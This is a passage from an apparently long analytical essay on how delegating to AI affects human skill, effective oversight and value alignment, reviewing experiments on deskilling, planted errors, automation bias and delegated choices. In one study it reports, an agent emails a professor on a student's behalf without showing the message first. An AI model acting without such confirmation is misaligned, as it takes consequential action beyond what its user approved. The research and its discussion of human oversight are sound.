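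The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learnt. Shen and Tamkin also used the screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they worked. Four people who left all the coding to the AI finished fastest, in an average of 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it about the code took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Groups of two and four are too small to support a conclusion, and these people chose their own approach, as Liu's participants did.

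The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat window. They expect people to learn even less from agents that write code without waiting for questions, because writing a question makes a person think about the problem. That seems plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

The students and programmers were learning something new. Most discussions of whether people lose a skill they already have draw their evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their skill is commonly measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

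*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 people they examined without AI after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

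Every centre introduced the AI, so the study had no comparison group that went without it and was not a full withdrawal test. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

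Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in workload to Poland's temporary suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The patients may have changed along with the workload. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the association with AI, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates were partly due to luck.

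Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier, so deskilling may not fully explain the decline. Either the doctors' own performance fell by more than the AI could make up, or something else lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. The records are not enough to determine which happened.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading, that doctors who rely on software to spot growths might turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. Yet *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

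A Norwegian trial came closer to the right design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
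|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced Norwegian doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced Norwegian doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether.

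The result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The software also never raised their detection rate, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from it, but their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. A comparison group that never used AI would have shown whether it did.

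*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors that also found no decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in the examinations they did without AI, and the others did not change significantly. Like the Polish doctors, they all kept using AI in some examinations, so continued use alone can't explain why the Polish rate fell. But this study was not randomised either, and the doctors may have improved over three years for other reasons. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that beginners learn less when an AI gives them the answers.

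### When people get better

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a program that plays the board game Go to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared, and players tried new moves more often. Tournament games are a natural withdrawal test because players may study with a program beforehand but have to choose every move themselves. However, the study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and players may have memorised some of the better moves rather than learnt to find them.

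Randomised experiments have found gains too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Participants again chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may not be due to how they used it.

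Two other experiments used AI purely for teaching. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (274 participants), people given mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people given no help. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a robot while an AI displayed the path an expert would take. They also took three tests without this guidance and did better than the control group.

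There is less evidence from colonoscopy training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with detection software later had better results, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. An October 2026 review of randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that none had tested trainees in a later period without AI.

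In the clearest of these successes, people kept doing the part of the task they needed to learn. Go professionals still chose their moves, and the trainees still did the stitching. None of these cases involves full delegation. A person may learn something about choosing flats by reading an agent's explanation of why it chose one over another, but probably won't by only receiving the keys.

### Never learnt, lost, or a brief slump

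A survey of lung specialists, *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, defines deskilling as the decline of existing skills when automation reduces independent practice. By that definition, Shen and Tamkin's programmers did not lose a skill, since they had never used Trio. A low score after the system is removed can also reflect a temporary slump in effort or attention. Someone who never learned the skill needs teaching, someone whose skill has declined needs practice, and someone in a slump may need only a little time.

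A full withdrawal test can tell them apart by the pattern of scores. These invented figures show what to look for on a test marked out of 100:

| | Pretest | Just after removal | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group, beginners | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| AI users who never learnt | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Comparison group, veterans | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| AI users who lost skill | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| AI users in a slump | 80 | 65 | 80 |

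Just after the system is removed, all three groups of AI users would do worse than their comparison groups. Researchers need the pretest to tell beginners who never learnt from veterans who got worse, and the delayed retest to tell whether a decline is lasting or temporary.

If former users work unaided every day during that month, a recovery could mean either that a slump has passed or that they have relearnt a lost skill. To tell which, the experimenter could randomly assign half of them to practise and ask the other half not to do the task. If both halves recover, they had been in a slump. If only those who practised recover, they had lost skill but could regain it.

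The Norwegian doctors went straight back to working unaided, and the experienced ones performed about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase. An average over that many examinations could hide worse performance in the first two weeks. Comparing each doctor's earliest examinations after the system was removed with later ones would help to show whether performance dropped at first, but the early rates would be imprecise because they would be based on few examinations.

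Liu's participants are harder to classify. Most adults learnt fractions at school and wouldn't forget them in 15 minutes. In the second experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the test than on the pretest, but the test problems were harder. The comparison group's scores held steady despite this, probably because those people had just practised on 11 problems. The people who asked for answers may have done worse only because they missed that practice, without losing any skill.

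An extra group could spend the practice period on an unrelated puzzle and then take the test. If former AI users did as well as this group, the AI would only have deprived them of practice. If they did worse, using the AI would have done some separate harm, perhaps by making unaided work feel slow, which is one of the explanations Liu and colleagues offer for the skipping. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they can't tell whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

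### What if the system is always there?

Someone could accept all these results and still doubt that they matter. Accountants no longer practise long division, and their clients are no worse off. In the earlier worked example, losing a skill meant only 0.4 fewer correct decisions per hundred when the system was available 95% of the time. Losing a skill also need not make people less able to live as they want, if it frees them for something they care about more.

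*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) makes the objection more precise with an economic model. In one version of the model, basic skill keeps its value because people need it to instruct and oversee an AI, and advanced expertise still earns a premium. AI directly replaces intermediate skill, which earns little. If the model is right, people who let their intermediate skill fade are making a sensible choice. But the model assumes this pattern rather than deriving it from data, and it doesn't explain how people could become experts without first acquiring intermediate skill.

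People may have to decide without the system during an outage. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that doctors who are used to AI may do worse than they originally did if a cyberattack suddenly takes it away. This is a strong reason to maintain people's ability to make decisions that can't wait, although a hospital could keep a backup system from another company, which might cost less than maintaining every doctor's skills.

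People also need skill while the system is running, to judge what it produces. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, guidelines for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes. The guidelines acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession. But in Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI fell furthest behind those without it on questions about finding errors in code, the questions closest to checking an AI's work.

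Judging and doing are different skills, though. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook, and a tenant can see that a flat is too far from work. When mistakes are this obvious, people can lose the ability to do a task and still supervise the system that does it. But supervising may require much of the skill needed to do the work if mistakes are hidden, as in a scan or a thousand lines of code. A withdrawal test should therefore measure both judging and doing. For example, former users might choose a flat unaided and also say which of two agents' shortlists is better.

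The shortlist task would also measure whether people can switch to another company's system. Suppose a firm has left its purchasing to one company's agent for three years, and the company doubles its fee. To leave, the firm has to work out whether a rival's agent is any good and keep buying supplies during the switch. If none of its staff can still judge a purchase, the firm has to rely on the rival's own sales figures or an independent tester, and its current provider may know this when setting the fee.

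The objection therefore holds only for tasks where mistakes are easy to see, delays do little harm, several good suppliers compete, and users still have the judgement needed to switch between them. For other tasks, an organisation can keep a few people in practice, since not everyone needs the skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, much as Bainbridge recommended a spell of manual control in every shift. That works for people who already know the job, but when they retire, their replacements will come from today's trainees, for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

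## Testing whether people still control the outcome when the system is wrong

People who can still do a task alone may no longer affect how it turns out, because a system now does it and they approve whatever it produces. Organisations had this problem long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. For example, shareholders can in principle overrule a company's directors, and directors can overrule its executives, but the executives often approve whatever the divisions below them propose. A boss who knows little about a proposal is right to approve it if the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same things, because the boss's own choice would probably be worse.

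Their model works just as well with an AI system in the subordinate's place. Suppose the best option is worth 1 to the person and the others are worth nothing. The system finds its own preferred option with probability e, and 90% of the time that is also the best one for the person. The person chooses an effort E, which is their probability of finding the best option themselves. If they find it, they choose it. If they don't, they accept the system's recommendation, and if there is none, nothing happens. With an effort cost of E²/2, the person's expected payoff is

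E + (1 − E) × 0.9e − E²/2

Each extra unit of effort gains 1 − 0.9e and costs E, so the best effort is

E = 1 − 0.9e

| Chance that the system is informed | Person's best effort | Person's expected payoff | Decisions in which a bad recommendation takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 5.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.87 | 8.1% |

The system now nearly always finds something, so the person's payoff rises and checking is seldom worth the trouble. But the person recognises a bad recommendation only if they have found the best option themselves, so the share of bad recommendations they overrule falls from 55% to 14.5%. The erosion claim predicts this loss of effective control, though the change would be an improvement if judged by efficiency.

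One part of the model doesn't apply to machines. A human subordinate puts in less effort if his boss keeps overruling him, which gives her a reason to do it less often, but overruling software doesn't reduce its effort.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement much like a veto, in which the subordinate starts without approval and the boss can stop the project later, but at some loss to herself. She steps in only when she would lose more by letting the mistake stand. Likewise, someone who has to repack and post a kettle to undo an agent's purchase will probably keep one that is slightly wrong. An experimenter should therefore record how much time, effort or money it takes to overrule each decision, as well as whether people do it.

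Unlike the person in this model, an employee who reviews a system's output often doesn't bear the loss from a mistake, so the employer has to pay them to check carefully. Suppose a careful check takes 50 cents' worth of effort and always finds an error, and the reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final decision is correct. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises the chance of a bonus by only 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $5 per case to make checking worthwhile. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus must be at least $50, and the employer pays it almost every time.

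Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a firm may respond by giving up on oversight or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look. Lu and Tomlin (2025) similarly show that managers given a prediction machine may put less effort into their own forecasts, as summarised in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

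### Planting errors

A *seeded-error test* measures how much effective control people still have. The experimenter takes cases with known answers, makes the system's output wrong in a random selection of them, and mixes these with the rest. People accept or overrule each output, and the experimenter records what share of the wrong outputs and what share of the right outputs they overrule. A comparison group decides the same cases without the system, because people may accept a wrong answer that they would have given anyway.

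Psychologists call uncritical reliance on automated output *automation bias* and divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. A pharmacist makes an error of commission by dispensing a wrong dose that the software recommended, and an error of omission by missing a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. Experimenters should test both bad recommendations and missing warnings, since someone who is good at rejecting bad advice may never look for problems the software doesn't flag.

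Suppose a bank's system approves or rejects 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer overrules 30 of the wrong decisions and 45 of the 900 correct ones. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong decision always corrects it, so the number of correct decisions is

900 − 45 + 30 = 885

With the reviewer's veto, accuracy is 88.5%, compared with 90% for the system alone. If all errors count equally, removing the veto would be more efficient, even before counting the reviewer's salary.

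The reviewer does have some ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, since they overrule 30% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones. They still lower accuracy because right decisions outnumber wrong ones nine to one. At the same overrule rates, the veto would raise accuracy if the system were wrong in more than one case in seven. Even at the current error rate, the veto would be worth keeping if the errors the reviewer corrects were, on average, more than one and a half times as harmful as the ones they introduce.

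Whether a reviewer has lost effective control depends on how well reviewers do without the system. A reviewer using the system might get 30 of 100 cases right when the system is wrong. If reviewers working without it get 60 of those cases right, the system's errors have made this reviewer lose control over 30 of them. If they also get only 30 right, the reviewer has lost no control and is just bad at such cases.

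### Poor judgement or reluctance?

Someone may leave an error standing because they can't see it, or because they suspect it but don't want to intervene. *Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that every output arouses some suspicion, on average more for wrong outputs than for right ones, and that people overrule an output when their suspicion passes a threshold. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Reluctance (c) is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. If H is the share of wrong outputs overruled and F is the share of right outputs overruled, then

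d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. Here are three reviewers who each catch 30 of the system's 100 errors:

| Right decisions overruled, out of 900 | Joint accuracy | Discrimination (d′) | Reluctance (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 45 | 88.5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 225 | 70.5% | 0.15 | 0.6 |

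An experimenter who counted only the errors caught would rate the two reviewers equally. The reviewer who overrules a single right decision can tell right from wrong very well but holds back, so a manager could get more corrections by encouraging them to object. The reviewer who overrules 225 can hardly tell the difference, and the same encouragement would do damage by leading them to overrule more right decisions. To check which problem people have, the experimenter can raise the reward for catching errors. If people had been holding back, they will overrule more decisions, both right and wrong but especially wrong, and d′ will stay about the same.

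Reluctance to overrule the system isn't necessarily a fault. When only one decision in ten is wrong, the reviewer in the bank example would be more accurate with a much higher threshold. At the most accurate threshold, they would catch only 8 errors and overrule 5 right decisions, for a joint accuracy of 90.3%. If the bank trained this reviewer purely for accuracy, they would have almost no effective control, and the bank would gain only 0.3 percentage points over having no reviewer.

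### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers to seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult the chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

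In the first experiment, with 359 people, those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

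The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because each planted error was the answer people tend to think of anyway. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and people with a wrong chatbot were 14 percentage points less accurate than that group. But the 14-point gap understates the effect of asking the chatbot, because it includes puzzles for which people didn't open the chat. If people working alone would have done equally well on the puzzles they asked about and the ones they didn't, the wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles they asked about.

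Following the chatbot may still have been sensible. Participants could not have known it would be wrong half the time, and someone who usually gets good answers from a chatbot has reason to expect another good one. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

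In another of their experiments, half of the 450 participants had an incentive to be careful. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learnt immediately whether they had been right. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
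| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers overruled, after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers overruled, after opening the chat | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The last two rows imply that discrimination rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while reluctance fell only from 1.0 to 0.8. These figures are rough because they pool different people and puzzles, but participants seem to have become much better at spotting wrong answers and only slightly more willing to object.

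They also solved many more puzzles alone when they were offered money and given feedback. With or without these incentives and feedback, people solved just over 70% as many puzzles when the chatbot was wrong as people did without a chatbot. Relative to what people could do alone, incentives and feedback therefore did little to protect them from the chatbot's errors. This comparison is imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which helped. Feedback would be harder to provide outside the laboratory, where a tenant may never find out that a better flat was available.

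In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Dolan (2026) quotes Shaw advising other experimenters to let people decide whether and how to consult a real AI, instead of showing them an answer labelled as AI-generated. Experimenters should also let people decline to decide, because a test that offers only "accept" and "overrule" would miss any drop in their willingness to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are paid to be accurate.

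### A chatbot that withholds its answer

A chatbot that asks questions instead of answering them might leave people with more control. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment on this by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that studies policy and behaviour. The team randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and the United States to have no chatbot, an optional one, one they had to message before answering, or a reflective one they also had to message. The reflective chatbot had instructions to encourage thought and not to give answers.

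In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered them a better room free. Some had paid the hotel $300 and others a $30 deposit, none of it refundable. Without a chatbot, those who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel than those who had paid $30. Requiring participants to use the ordinary chatbot cut this gap to 16 points, while the reflective one made no significant difference.

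In another scenario, a taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes to an airport. Without a chatbot, people who read that the passenger had missed the flight were 32 points more likely to switch to the less reliable route than people who read that the trip had gone well. When people had to use the ordinary chatbot, the difference was 10 points, significantly smaller than with the reflective chatbot.

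In one task, the ordinary chatbot gave poor advice even though no one had planted an error. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online bundle for $125. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription for $125, a decoy that makes the bundle look like a bargain. The chatbot could identify the decoy as a sales trick and then still recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. The decoy had more influence on people who had to use this chatbot than on people who had no chatbot. BIT reports no such increase for the reflective version.

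A chatbot that withholds its answer may therefore do less good when the answer is right and less harm when it is wrong. BIT's trial can't establish this, because it didn't randomly vary whether the advice was right. Many participants also dropped out. Of those without a chatbot, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary one and 65% of those who had to use the reflective one. The people who stayed may have been more patient or liked chatbots more.

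### What a low rate of overruling means

Outside the laboratory, the only evidence is often a record of how frequently people overrule a system. In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. About 30% fell into a group that in practice received little help. Clerks had the final say, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics suggested they overruled just under 1 in 100 results.

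Other evidence suggests that many clerks did not agree with the software. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider each decision and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned one. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that the software also recorded every change and prompted clerks for a written justification. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research on oversight focused on people's mental limits and neglected working conditions like these.

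The count may also miss clerks who resisted the system without overruling it. Clerks recorded interview answers by choosing from fixed lists, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work, so a clerk who wanted a different result could pick a different option. After criticism from campaigners and auditors and a defeat in the Constitutional Court, the government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019.

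A clerk who overrules the software in 1% of cases could have perfect control or almost none, depending on how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the clerk may be catching every error, but if it is wrong in 20%, the clerk is catching at most one error in twenty.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. Software predicted how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges often overruled the software during the study period, October 2016 to March 2020.

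A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct, however poor her judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, but the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants whom other judges released.

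On average, the judges' overruling raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overruled the software, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. The better and worse judges overruled the software at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race.

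All these judges had formal authority, and they changed outcomes. But most of them seem to have had poor reasons for overruling the system, at least for predicting misconduct, so their overruling it is not evidence of effective control. If judges kept the veto only when their use of it met an efficiency criterion, nine in ten would lose it. The remaining judges could not be identified by how often they used the veto.

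Researchers need similar cases with and without a system's output to tell whether people follow the system or merely agree with it. The economist Albright found such cases in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the software's risk predictions stayed the same. The judges were therefore doing more than learning about the defendants. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to a judge, who can point to it if a release goes badly.

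Sometimes a software fault introduces the errors by accident. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied a child-protection hotline where a glitch caused a tool to show call workers some wrong risk scores. After the hotline adopted the tool, workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, but they followed its recommendations less often when the glitch had made the score wrong. A single rate of overruling could not have shown that the tool influenced workers without their following it blindly.

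An organisation that plants errors in live work has to correct any that people miss before the errors affect anyone. It also has to decide how often to plant them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people check more when the system is less reliable, so a test with many errors would make them look more vigilant than they usually are. But rare errors require a long test. At one planted error per 100 decisions, planting 100 errors takes 10,000 decisions, and even then the measured catch rate could easily be off by 9 percentage points.

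Planted errors could also make it cheaper to keep reviewers vigilant. The employer knows where the errors are, so it can pay reviewers for catching them instead of paying for every correct decision. If one case in twenty contains a planted error, a $10 reward for each one caught averages about 50 cents per case, which covers the 50 cents of effort that a check takes. The earlier example required $50 per case. The employer would also need to penalize reviewers for overruling correct outputs, because otherwise they could earn the reward by rejecting everything.

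### Seconds per decision

Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine through its speed alone. An experimenter should therefore vary speed separately from accuracy, because a new system often brings more of both. For one reviewer who works eight hours without a break, the time available is easy to calculate:

| Decisions per day | Seconds per decision | Share the reviewer could check for a minute each |
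|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.5% |

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the cases they examine for a minute each. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and the reviewer picks cases at random, they will catch less than 4% of all errors. Giving every case a minute would take 21 reviewers, or 209 at 100,000 decisions a day. One reviewer could do much better if the system reliably flagged the cases in which it was likely to be wrong.

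Shaw and Nave tested a limit close to the second row of the table. In an experiment with 485 people, some had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked:

| Puzzles solved | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| By people who used the chatbot at least twice, when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| By people who used the chatbot at least twice, when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

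A correct chatbot more than made up for the lack of time. With a wrong chatbot, people under time pressure solved only about one puzzle in eight, but they followed its wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit did (72.3% compared with 74.6%).

Time pressure had a larger effect on what happened after people rejected a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave's combined analysis of their experiments implies that about three-quarters of these rejections led to the right answer without time pressure, but fewer than a third did with the 30-second limit. Some people may have run out of time, since an unanswered puzzle counted as wrong. Either way, people under time pressure still overruled the chatbot but usually failed to replace its answer with the right one. When a decision has more than two possible answers, experimenters therefore need to record how often overruling an error leads to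 the right answer.

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that speed and trust reinforce each other. In the model, a boss can keep investigating a subordinate's proposal while the product slowly goes out of date. The shorter the product's life, the less time she spends checking, and if she expects the subordinate's choice to suit her well enough, she approves it without checking.

An experimenter could separate the effects of speed and accuracy by randomly assigning each person a system that is right 80% or 95% of the time and a limit of 5, 30 or 300 seconds per decision. If people with 300 seconds correct the same share of errors with either system, but people with 5 seconds correct a far smaller share, speed is the problem, and an organisation can restore control by slowing the system down or hiring more reviewers. If people correct a smaller share of the more accurate system's errors even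 with 300 seconds, they have stopped using the time they have, so more time alone won't restore control.

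## Checking whether delegated choices match people's values

People can keep the ability to do a task and the right to overrule the system, and still end up with a result that doesn't fit their values. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from political writing. 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on their opinions of proposals such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. An AI model then wrote its own version from the writer's paragraph, their notes, or just a rating of how strongly they agreed. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

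Other people then read both versions without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Writers generally disliked the idea that AI made them look more extreme, but warning a second group about this beforehand had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it.

It is less clear that the AI misrepresented the writers. The comparison treats each writer's own paragraph as the true statement of their opinion, but someone who struggles to put a strong view into words may find the AI's version more accurate. About half of those who preferred the AI's version gave this reason. Others may accept looking more extreme in exchange for clearer writing. When Röttger and colleagues selected AI versions that exaggerated about half as much, writers preferred the AI's text in 49% of cases,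 down from 59%.

Choices can also drift away from a person's values before the person has anything to overrule. Schlonsak, Jetter and Matthies (2026), in *The Cost of Convenience*, argue that people who delegate repeatedly see only the options and framings that the system presents, which they call *decision horizons*. They offer a conceptual argument without data, but it applies to the earlier flat-hunting example. If an agent lists five flats near the office, its owner can reject all five and never learn about one near her sister.

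### Regret, stated values or reflection?

To test whether a system's choices match a person's values, an experimenter needs some standard for what that person values. Regret is the easiest to collect, because the experimenter only has to ask people afterwards whether they wish the system had chosen differently. But people can't regret missing a flat they never heard of. They may also regret a choice because of bad luck, such as rain on the day of an outdoor dinner they would have booked themselves.

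Regret may also have little to do with the choice itself. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send emails. In one task, it emailed a professor without first showing the student the message. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as a concern, and one said there should have been a check despite having told the agent to send the email. Students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 out of 5 for this task, compared with 2.40 for a task in which it checked which version of an assignment to submit. A mistake with the assignment could have harmed them more, but they could still check the file before submitting it.

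Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, which means being sorry that an agent acted without permission, even if it did the job well. This is a complaint about process, in Sen's sense, so it can occur even when the agent's choice perfectly matches the person's values. But the evidence for separating complaints about process from value match is weak. The email was also the task students rated least successful, at 3.70 out of 5, while the other four scored at least 4.30, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. The students answered immediately, and no comparison group had a human assistant send the email.

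The experimenter could instead ask people in advance what they value. The difficulty is that people leave things out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Their experiment tested whether an AI learns more from people's instructions or from their past choices. A group of 267 Americans chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. The AI tried to predict the new choices:

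| Basis of the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| AI with no information about the person | 65% |
| AI with the person's written instructions | 71% |
| AI with instructions that another AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| AI with the person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Standard economic model fitted to the same choices | 75% |

An AI given two of a person's earlier choices was as accurate as one given written instructions, provided the choices were not easy ones. But past choices had only a small advantage over instructions, about 0.4 of a decision in 13, and instructions worked better for 28% of people. Participants were also bad at telling which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate AI to act for them, which is not significantly better than chance.

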